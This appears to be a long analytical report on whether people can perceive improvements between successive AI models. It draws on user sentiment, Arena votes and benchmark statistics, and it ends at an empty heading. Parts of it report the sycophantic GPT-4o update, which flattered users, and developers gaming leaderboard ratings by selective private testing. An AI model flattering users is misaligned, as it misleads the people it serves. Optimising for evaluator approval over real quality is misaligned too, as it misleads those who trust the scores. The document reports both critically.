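DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had the worst reception in the data, yet people who compared it with other models often admired it. Many of the complaints came from people who couldn't get it to load. The study also counted 119 qualifying posts about DeepSeek's models before the release and 2,253 after it, so it was largely comparing two different groups of people.

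Claude 4 had the best reception, but Claude Code became generally available at the same time. In samples of 100 posts on the topics that were shrinking before the release and growing after it, mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 to 64. People may have liked the model, the tool or the combination, and the posts don't show which. When GPT-4o came out in 2024, the fastest-growing complaint was about a gap between expectations and reality. OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most users couldn't yet try, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the complaint had little to do with the text model.

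After GPT-5 came out, some people said the model itself was worse, describing trouble with writing and programming as well as the loss of a companion. The mood partly recovered with GPT-5.1 three months later, mostly because there were fewer complaints about removed features.

The long-run trends are the best reason not to treat the mood of posts as a measure of capability. The share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. Both companies' models became far more capable during those years, so something other than capability must account for much of the difference.

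Reddit users are probably more technical than most chatbot users, and the classifier made some mistakes when Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked it against human readers. A bigger problem is that people post about prices, outages and lost features along with quality.

### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was withdrawing GPT-4o, thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many said that its successors lacked its empathy.

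Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with scripted conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, among them a recent bereavement, panic attacks and a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot. Each scenario had ten user messages, and each of three models went through it five times, which produced 2,100 replies. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Three of them matter most here:

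| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Although the differences in empathy were small enough to be chance (p = 0.115), the other two changes were not. The newer models were better at recognising when someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In the panic-attack scenario, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 on advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

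Averages understate the difference in crisis detection. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes their distress. GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, and it missed the crisis in two of five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman point out that a person in crisis is in a poor position to judge whether the chatbot has detected it. A user could therefore benefit greatly from this kind of improvement without noticing it.

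The researchers conclude that users felt a change in the balance between caution and engagement and mistook it for a loss of empathy. The evidence doesn't quite support that. No human rated the replies, and the scoring tool belongs to a company that one of the researchers founded. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, so the test may have been too easy to separate them. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than GPT-5, and the researchers used neither model inside ChatGPT, where people had formed their opinions.

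A simpler explanation for some of the grief is that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive and had it use fewer emoji. VentureBeat reports that the company cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. The scoring rubric measured whether a reply recognised and validated the user's feelings, which a plain reply can do as well as a gushing one. People who called the newer models cold may have accurately described a change in manner, even if "empathy" was the wrong word for it.

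Keeman and Keeman also suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, and that people remember the best moments of an experience better than the average. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and few people mourned it. The researchers answer that ordinary users had hardly talked to o4-mini. Nobody has tested whether memorable replies caused the attachment to GPT-4o.

### When a model gets worse

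People have sometimes noticed a decline before a company's tests detected it. Some expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, though automated evaluations didn't support those doubts and trial users didn't share them. After the full release, many ordinary users noticed too, and VentureBeat reports that they complained of "cartoonish" flattery.

So OpenAI got the wrong answer from users' ratings and the right one from the testers, probably because the two groups were judging different things. Users give a thumbs-up to one reply at a time, and a single flattering reply can be pleasant. The testers were asking whether the model behaved as it should, and a habit of flattery is easier to recognise after many conversations. Unfortunately, the testers had only an uneasy impression to set against favourable numbers.

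A second case involved no new model. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One bug sent requests to servers configured for a different use. It affected under 1% of requests to Sonnet 4 at the start and 16% in its worst hour. Another sometimes put stray characters into replies, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. The third disrupted how the software chose the next piece of text.

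Users complained that Claude had gotten worse, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The bugs could also cause repeated failures for one user and none for another, which made the complaints look inconsistent, although many were correct.

Users who complain all the time will also be complaining when a model gets worse, so these cases do not show that users are good at detecting decline. In the data of Rahimzadeh and colleagues, negative posts outnumbered positive ones by nearly two to one, and performance decline was a common theme. To measure how well users detect a worse model, a researcher would need to count their false alarms, the times when complaints rose although nothing had changed. Without that count, early complaints are hard to interpret, as Anthropic found with Claude Code in 2026.

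The record also overrepresents declines that people noticed, since companies rarely publish accounts of those that nobody noticed. Still, people plausibly notice losses more easily than gains. A user can compare a chatbot's failure today with its success at the same task yesterday, but has to think of asking for something new to find out that the chatbot can now do it.

### What the public thinks AI can do

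If most people had missed the progress in AI, their view of its present abilities should lag well behind the view of people who work with the newest models. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups by surveying 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. According to a Korean-language summary, 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the central question had respondents estimate when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional.

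The public and the staff had similar views of what AI could already do, which is evidence against the idea that the public is stuck with its first impression of ChatGPT. But 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

The survey is weaker evidence that people perceive improvement for themselves. Someone can learn from the news that AI solves hard mathematical problems without seeing any change in their own chatbot. The survey also asked about AI in general, so it can't show whether anyone noticed a difference between one model and the next. And the public sample may look better informed than the country is, because it came from an opt-in online panel and the analysis left out "don't know" answers, which made up 12% to 21% depending on the question. Employees weren't offered a "don't know" option, although they could skip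 a question.

Another result in the survey fits the idea of a hidden gain better. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less of the usual, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The two groups agree fairly well about what AI can do but report very different benefits. In September, *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described a similar tension, calling the technology "underwhelming in daily use" and its trajectory terrifying.

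The employees may have better models, more practice, or jobs that involve more programming. They may also be inclined to think well of their employer's product. Sacher and colleagues asked people for estimates instead of timing their work, so the survey doesn't show how much of the gap is real.

### Telling models apart and choosing the better one

None of these cases separates the ability to tell two successive models apart from the ability to pick the better one. A vote between two answers mixes the two, because a 50% split can mean that nobody sees a difference or that people see one but disagree about which answer is better.

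Food researchers use a triangle test to find out whether people can tell two products apart. A taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and has to pick the odd one out. Tasters who guess will be right a third of the time, and they don't have to say which sample is nicer. A version for AI models would give judges two answers from the old model and one from the new, all to the same request. If judges picked the odd one out more than a third of the time, they could tell the models apart, whatever they thought of the quality.

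The researcher would have to remove differences in formatting and length, as the developer of the GPT-5 test tried to do, or judges could succeed without reading the answers. The researcher should also use many requests from the judges' own work, to avoid the weakness of Karpathy's poll. Some of these requests should have answers that the researcher can check, because on those the judges' choices could show whether they had noticed the improvement itself or only a change in style.

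## Comparing models by side-by-side votes

Arena, formerly LMArena, already runs a blind test in which people submit their own requests and vote for the answer they prefer, rather than picking the odd one out. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models based on 9.2 million votes.

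### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any request and sees answers from two models labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. The site discards conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count towards the rankings if the voter knew the models' names.

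Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that mostly met strong opponents. Arena therefore uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor a single rating and assumes that only the difference between two ratings matters. If model A is rated d points above model B, the expected share of wins for A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

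The 400 is a convention from chess. Thurstone's formula uses a slightly different curve but gives nearly the same answers.

A program finds the ratings by starting with provisional numbers and adjusting them until they make the recorded votes, taken together, as probable as possible. It gives less weight to each vote on a pair of models that the site shows often, so that frequent pairings don't dominate. It can also treat a tie as half a win for each side.

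The ratings allow comparisons between models that never appeared in the same vote. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This helps when comparing distant generations, since older models eventually leave the site, but it assumes that all models fit into one order of strength. That assumption fails if voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

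### What a crowd can establish

The table shows how many votes it takes to have an 80% chance of telling a gap from an even split, using a 5% significance test. It counts only decisive votes, those for A or B.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 30 points | 54.3% | about 1,050 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 191 points | 75.0% | about 30 |

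For small gaps, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

Suppose 1,050 people each vote once on two models that are 30 points apart. About 570 will choose the stronger model and 480 the weaker one. The result is good evidence of a difference, although none of these people could have established it alone. Even someone who voted 20 times on the same pair would have a 27% chance of choosing the weaker model more often, and a 16% chance of splitting their votes evenly.

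LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's ranking software, gives sample ratings from votes released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124, and a preview version from March scored 1,098. Their 95% error ranges do not overlap, but the 26-point gap means people would choose the later version only about 54% of the time.

At a gap of 191 points, voters prefer the stronger model 75% of the time. The usual threshold for a just noticeable difference is also 75%, but it is based on correct answers to questions such as which of two weights is heavier, and a vote for a preferred response has no correct answer. The quarter of votes that go to the weaker model may come from people who missed the difference or from people who noticed it and had different priorities.

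### The gaps between recent models

On Arena's scale, the 70 to 30 preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 would be a gap of 147 points. Most of the recent gaps are far smaller. The table compares newer and older models on Arena's overall and hard-prompt leaderboards, both from 22 November 2026.

| Older and newer model | Overall gap | Win rate for newer model | Hard-prompt gap | Win rate for newer model |
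|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | −2 | 49.7% | −8 | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 0 | 50.0% | −6 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | −2 | 49.7% | −5 | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.5 | +6 | 50.9% | +5 | 50.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro and V2.6-Pro | +15 | 52.2% | +12 | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Carbon | +29 | 54.2% | +29 | 54.2% |

Some pairs are further apart than others. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 4 Carbon may not be the direct replacement for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Effort settings also differed, with Fable 5 running at high effort and its two successors at the maximum setting.

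Most of the Claude gaps are too small to interpret. In October 2025, the top model's rating on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) was based on 9,408 votes and had a margin of error of 7 points either way. With errors of that size, a gap between two models is convincing only if it is about 10 points or more. Ratings also drift over time. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 1,493 points on an earlier Arena leaderboard to 1,498 in November, a bigger change than the overall gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

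Extra reasoning also makes little difference to the votes. Opus 4.6 at high effort scores 7 points above the same model's ordinary entry, which corresponds to a 51% win rate.

Voters' preferences are also modest between models that differ much more in price and size. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader, would win 63% of decisive votes against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena describes as offering solid performance at a hundredth of the price. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, is 222 points behind the leader and would still win more than one vote in five against it.

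Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over two other models barely changes on Arena's hard prompts, which were supposed to separate models better. A language model checks each prompt for seven qualities, including complexity, specificity and technical accuracy, and Arena classes a prompt as hard if it has at least six of them. On these prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Granite grows from 222 points to 227, and its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash shrinks from 91 to 88.

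### Easy requests set a ceiling

In the earlier example of two models that differ on only one request in ten, a voter picks the newer one 55% of the time, which is a gap of about 35 points on Arena's scale. Further improvement on that tenth of requests cannot widen the gap. It can grow only if people ask harder questions or start preferring the newer model's answers to the easy ones.

Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python, 66.7% on writing poems and 53.3% on recommending films. These win rates correspond to gaps ranging from nearly 590 rating points to 23. The judge was another language model and 30 prompts is a small sample, but the results still show that the two models could look far apart or nearly equal depending on what people asked.

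A single overall rating depends on the mix of requests as well as on the models. Fable 5.2 leads the creative-writing leaderboard of Arena (2026) with 1,525 points, but it ranks eighth overall and fourteenth on hard prompts. The overall ranking may therefore be a poor guide for a novelist or a physicist choosing a model.

### Errors that voters miss

Harder requests do not help if voters can't judge the answers. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13b. The students did not know which model was which. They checked facts with a search engine and usually spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

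| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama-2-13b |
|---|---|---|
| Original voters | 76.3% | 81.2% |
| First expert | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| Second expert | 89.4% | 86.9% |

The rating gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 is about 200 points when calculated from the original voters' judgments, and 270 or 370 points when calculated from the experts'. Voters and experts judged the same answers, so the difference comes from the judging. The researchers attribute most of the extra disagreement between voters and experts to voters' mistakes and to factual errors the voters overlooked.

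The original voters still chose the right model overall, and they agreed with an expert on 73% to 83% of comparisons, compared with 79% to 90% agreement between the two experts. Ordinary votes were therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better in early 2024, but they understated how much better it was.

That understatement could be larger now, because the best models' errors are probably harder to find. Arena's published ratings include no comparable expert check of the late-2026 models. Its "Expert" leaderboard is named for the prompts, not the voters. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it covers the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth and specificity. People who ask such questions may know the subject well, but they aren't required to check the answers.

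### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters can also be swayed by how an answer looks. If people tend to choose longer answers with more headings and lists, a developer can gain votes by training a model to write that way. Arena's answer, which it calls style control, is to add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + b·x)/400))

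where x measures how much longer A's answer is and b is the number of rating points that each unit of extra length is worth. The program estimates b from all the votes, along with the ratings. The gap d is then what the model predicts for answers of equal length.

Suppose that when two equally capable models compete, the one that writes twice as much wins 60% of the votes. A model that always wrote twice as much would gain 70 points, more than any gap in the table of recent models, without being any more capable. The correction would remove those points.

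A statistical correction for style can also remove some of the effect of quality. A more capable model may write a longer answer because it found three problems in a contract where the older model found one. If voters reward the extra findings, the correction may attribute part of that reward to length. It can't fully separate the two because they occur together. It also doesn't remove style effects that nobody has thought to measure.

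In August 2025 Arena found that style had a different effect for answers based on web searches, and returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula. In May 2026 the company began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the formula to account for each bias.

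### Voters become harder to please

Ratings do not measure whether people are satisfied, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. The "both are bad" votes give some indication of satisfaction and are the best evidence so far that expectations rise as models improve.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models that stayed the same during that time, such as dated versions that developers promise not to change. Voters could not know which models they were judging, so a model's reputation could not affect their votes.

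When the same two unchanged models were compared over time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share was flat in 2024, so people still agreed about which answer was better even as they became more likely to reject both.

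Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters, identified by network address, for at least a month each and found that the same voters became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. This suggests that the trend was not only a result of enthusiasts voting first and sceptics arriving later. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere.

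People may also have started asking harder questions. The increase remained when the researchers allowed for prompt difficulty, and it appeared even on easy prompts. However, their data contained labels for each prompt instead of its text, so they could have missed a subtle change. Voters may also have become better at finding flaws without wanting more from the models.

The models on the site improved quickly over these 15 months. A typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a gap of roughly 220 rating points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end, so the improvement didn't show up in how often people were disappointed with both answers.

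### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers have strong reasons to want a high rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site under code names and published the score of only one, which let them choose their best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every version is the same, because each score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by secretly submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. The error ranges overlapped, so the difference was consistent with chance, but four other models ranked between the two copies on the leaderboard.

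With errors of about that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That is more than most recent gaps between generations. In the paper's own simulation, where the versions also differ in quality, testing 20 versions gives a gain of around 50 points, although the paper's summary gives the gain as about 100 points from only 10.

New votes on the chosen model remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of a real talent for pleasing Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues trained one model on increasing amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, equivalent to about 200 rating points, but it improved little on other tasks. Llama 4 may be another example. Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the version Meta released ranked lower because it wasn't tuned for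 the leaderboard.

The paper also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it. This weakens comparisons between generations, because comparing a new model with an old one then depends on votes cast when people were asking different questions.

Arena defends private testing. Its FAQ argues that companies try many versions behind closed doors anyway, and that testing them on the site gives the public a say in which ones go forward. It has also changed some of its practices:

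- LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025.
- Since September 2025, a model that people tested before its release has carried a "preliminary" label until enough new votes come in.
- Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every developer may test several unreleased versions, and the company can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

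New votes should remove most of the luck from a published score. But Singh and colleagues also wanted a firm limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and publication of every result. Arena has adopted neither, so a developer can still use the site to find the version that voters like best. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

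### Judging work instead of answers

Voters can sometimes test a result instead of just reading it. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes Arena's website-building comparisons, in which two anonymous models build a site from the same request. Voters can click the buttons to see whether they work, though they may still prefer an attractive site with hidden faults.

In June 2026 Arena went further with a leaderboard for agents. It records what happens when people give models real work, including whether they complete the task, whether users praise or complain about the result, how well they follow corrections, and how reliably they use the computer's command line. These signals feed into Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), on which Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 are far apart:

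| Model | Text rating | Coding index | Task-completion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 | 1,263 | 1,243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 1,487 | 1,338 |

The index is not based on side-by-side votes, so the 224-point difference can't be converted into a win rate. Some of the difference may also reflect extra time and money, since Fable 5.2 typically took an hour and cost $33 per task, about twice as much in both respects as Fable 5.1. Still, a person who used both models only for chat would have little reason to suspect that they differed. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is eighth on the coding index but outside the top fifteen on both text leaderboards.

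Agent scores have their own problems. GPT-6.2 Astra is 34 points above GPT-6 Astra on the coding index but 21 points below it on task completion, so which one ranks higher depends on how Arena combines the signals. Arena has also had to revise the scores. Until September 2026, its score for following corrections measured only how well a model fixed mistakes after users pointed them out. A model earned no credit for getting the work right the first time, and Arena found that this had hidden the newest models' advantage of needing fewer corrections.

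## Testing two models on the same questions

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with votes by comparing two models' scores on a benchmark with known answers. The scores still depend partly on luck, because a different set of equally hard questions would have produced slightly different scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) notes that developers tend to highlight the highest score without testing whether the lead could be due to chance, and explains how to run that test.

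### A three-point gain on 500 questions

Suppose an old model gets 400 of 500 questions right, or 80%, and its successor gets 415, or 83%. Miller treats the 500 questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the test's makers could have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and its score on the larger set. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it is

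SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. This gives 1.8 points for the old model and 1.7 for the new one. If the scores came from two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points.

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large only one time in 20. The three-point gain is 1.2 times its standard error, so we can't distinguish it from luck using this comparison.

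But the two models answered the same questions, and many of those questions were easy for both or hard for both. A paired comparison uses this information by looking at the difference on each question. Suppose the new model fixes 35 answers that the old one got wrong and breaks 20 that the old one got right. Each fix counts as +1, each break as −1, and the other 445 questions as 0. The average is still three points, but its standard error is now

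SE = √(Var(d)/n) ≈ √(0.109/500) ≈ 0.015

where d is the difference on each question. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the gain is 2.03 times as large and just passes the 5% level.

The gain passes the test at the 5% level so narrowly that the choice of test matters. If the models were equally good, each of the 55 changed answers would be as likely to be a break as a fix, like a coin toss. Fifty-five tosses split 35 to 20 or more unevenly 5.8% of the time, so an exact test just misses the 5% level. The new model is probably better, but the 95% range for the gain runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points.

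The same two scores can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| Answers fixed | Answers broken | Standard error of the gain | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 points | under 0.1% |
| 35 | 20 | 1.5 points | 4% |
| 83 | 68 | 2.5 points | 22% |

The last row shows the expected result if questions that are hard for one model are no harder than average for the other, as the unpaired formula assumes. Readers who see only 80% and 83% can't tell which row applies. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired difference and its standard error along with the scores.

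An answer key also makes a small gain much easier to detect than votes do. In the main example, a voter who always recognises the right answer when only one model gives it, and otherwise picks at random, would choose the new model 51.5% of the time. The table shows how much evidence each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

| Method | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Paired comparison with an answer key | about 950 questions |
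| Unpaired comparison with an answer key | about 2,600 questions for each model |
| Side-by-side votes | about 8,700 votes |

Miller's own example, which uses slightly different assumptions, requires 969 questions to detect a three-point gap. If the true gain were three points, a researcher who repeated the experiment with 500 new questions each time would get a significant result only about half the time.

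### Repeated runs and related questions

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, because it picks each word partly at random. Researchers can reduce the effect of this randomness by asking every question several times and averaging the scores. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller calculates that asking twice reduces the variance of the model's score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Further repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. For a test of 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest gap between two models that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

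Miller advises against simply turning off the randomness in the model's answers. The model may then always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. Answers no longer vary between runs, but scores vary more between questions. The model may also behave differently from the one people use.

The formulas above also assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this tripled the standard error of one Anthropic model's score. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error was nearly twice as large as the simple formula gave. Doubling the paired standard error in the 500-question example would be enough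 to make the three-point gain indistinguishable from luck.

Developers usually report many tests at once, which is another source of error. Even if a new model is no better than the old one, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will show a significant difference. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for these calculations, reanalysed a public ranking of models, corrected for multiple comparisons, and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

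### Significant gains that are hard to notice

A significant result shows that a difference probably exists, but it may be tiny. If answers changed as often as in the 500-question example, about 95,000 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of only 0.3 points.

In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, such as how to get back into a locked account. Experts wrote a checklist for each question, and another language model used the checklists to score five answers from each model. From one version to the next, most models' scores changed by between −3% and +2%, but Qwen's rose by 16%. All these differences were significant at the 0.1% level in a paired test.

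Some newer models scored lower than older ones. Grok 4.20 scored 3% lower than Grok 4, and GPT 5.0 had the highest score of all 18 models, including the newer GPT 5.3.

A change of two points is small compared with the variation among answers. The average score was 82%, and one answer in ten scored below 65%. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 13 points. A random answer from a model two points better would then beat a random one from the other model only 54% of the time. Comparing answers to the same question would probably raise that figure, because the question's difficulty would affect both. But most users don't have an expert's checklist for judging the answers.

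The scoring model's ratings correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings on facts (0.96) than on tone and clarity (0.78). Meiklejohn and colleagues measured the quality of the advice. Their results suggest that users would struggle to notice most of the version changes, but they didn't test this directly.

The number of poor answers differed more between the models than their average scores might suggest. GPT 5.0 scored below 65% on 156 of its 2,250 answers, and Qwen 3 did so on 800. Users are more likely to notice a difference of that size, at least if the bad advice fails visibly.

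### Questions in other words

Benchmarks normally ask each question in one fixed wording, while users ask in their own words. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite benchmark questions without changing their meaning, usually producing seven to ten versions of each. They counted a model as reliable on a question only if it answered every version correctly.

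Two models with the same average can differ greatly by this measure. One model might always answer the same 60% of questions correctly and always fail on the rest, while another has a 60% chance on every question, whatever the wording. If someone asks each question in five ways, the first model will get 60% of the questions right every time. The second will get only 8% right every time, but 99% right at least once. A user who can recognise a wrong answer and ask again would prefer the second model, while a user who has to trust the first reply would prefer the first model.

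A milder version of this trade-off appeared between two generations of Meta's small Llama models. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had average scores within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Llama 3 scored 10.0 points higher when a model had to answer all five wordings of a question correctly, while Llama 3.1 scored 9.3 points higher when one correct answer was enough. A user could easily notice this difference, which the averages hide, but whether it felt like an improvement would depend on how they used the model.

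Running a model repeatedly on the same wording of a question shows only part of how much its answers vary. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two runs of Qwen3-8B disagreed about 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. A researcher who follows Miller's advice on repeated runs could therefore still overestimate how dependable a model is.

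Faghih and colleagues also examined 119 changes to models or their instructions, such as moving to a larger model, switching on reasoning or rewriting the prompt. None was a new release. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, its MMLU accuracy rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered reliably fell by 4.4 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this share rose faster than accuracy in all 16 comparisons of model size or reasoning. So a modest rise in accuracy can understate the improvement a user would experience on one kind of work and overstate it on another.

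### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

An average over different tasks can also hide changes in opposite directions. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise words, animals and people hidden in pictures. Its 12 kinds of task included animals drawn with keyboard symbols and figures made of coloured dots, as in tests for colour blindness. It also used ordinary animal photographs for comparison. The table shows some results for two pairs of older and newer models.

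| Task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary animal photographs | 78.6% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| Animals drawn with keyboard symbols | 44.6% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Figures made of coloured dots | 46.6% | 26.7% | 5.1% | 39.3% |
| Text with missing strokes | 0.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% | 78.1% |
| Mirrored text | 50.0% | 49.1% | 34.1% | 0.9% |
| Average of all 12 hidden-image tasks | 22.3% | 15.6% | 19.0% | 21.9% |

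The newer Gemini model did much better than the older one on text with missing strokes but much worse on mirrored text, so users who tried both models on only one of these would come to opposite conclusions about whether the model had improved. A user who showed the models ordinary photographs would be unlikely to notice either change.

Each model described each picture only once, but luck cannot explain the largest changes. GPT-5.1 recognised 143 of the 321 animals drawn with symbols, and GPT-5.5 recognised 3. Smaller changes are less convincing. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 0% to 7.7% on one set of fragmented Chinese characters, but that was only 3 of 39 pictures. On text made from letters and their shadows, GPT-5.5 recognised 56 of 200 pictures, up from 47. This would be good evidence of improvement if 9 pictures were newly recognised and none were lost, but not if 40 were newly recognised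 and 31 were lost, and the totals are consistent with either.

Part of GPT-5.5's decline could come from a change in how it describes pictures, since a description earned credit only if it named the hidden target. But it didn't do much better with direct questions. On a sample of 60 pictures, GPT-5.5 got 18% right, while two people who answered the same questions averaged 67%.

### When a test has no room left

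On a saturated test, a real improvement may not reach statistical significance. If the old model gets 495 of 500 questions right, a perfect successor can fix only five answers. Five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so the improvement would not be significant by the exact method at the usual 5% threshold.

Scores on a test can level off well below 100% if some of its questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the standard programming test for new models. The model gets a description of each problem and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after the best result rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

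OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, even though experts had already screened the whole set in 2024. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes to issues that the description left out.

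About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore faulty. An honest solver that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%, only three points above the best result at the time. The true ceiling is uncertain, because some faulty problems may still be solvable and the engineers did not examine the 362 problems outside their sample.

The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain some of the software projects to review solutions that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. A better model could therefore write code that people are more willing to accept, yet score no higher on the benchmark.

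### When a model has seen the answers

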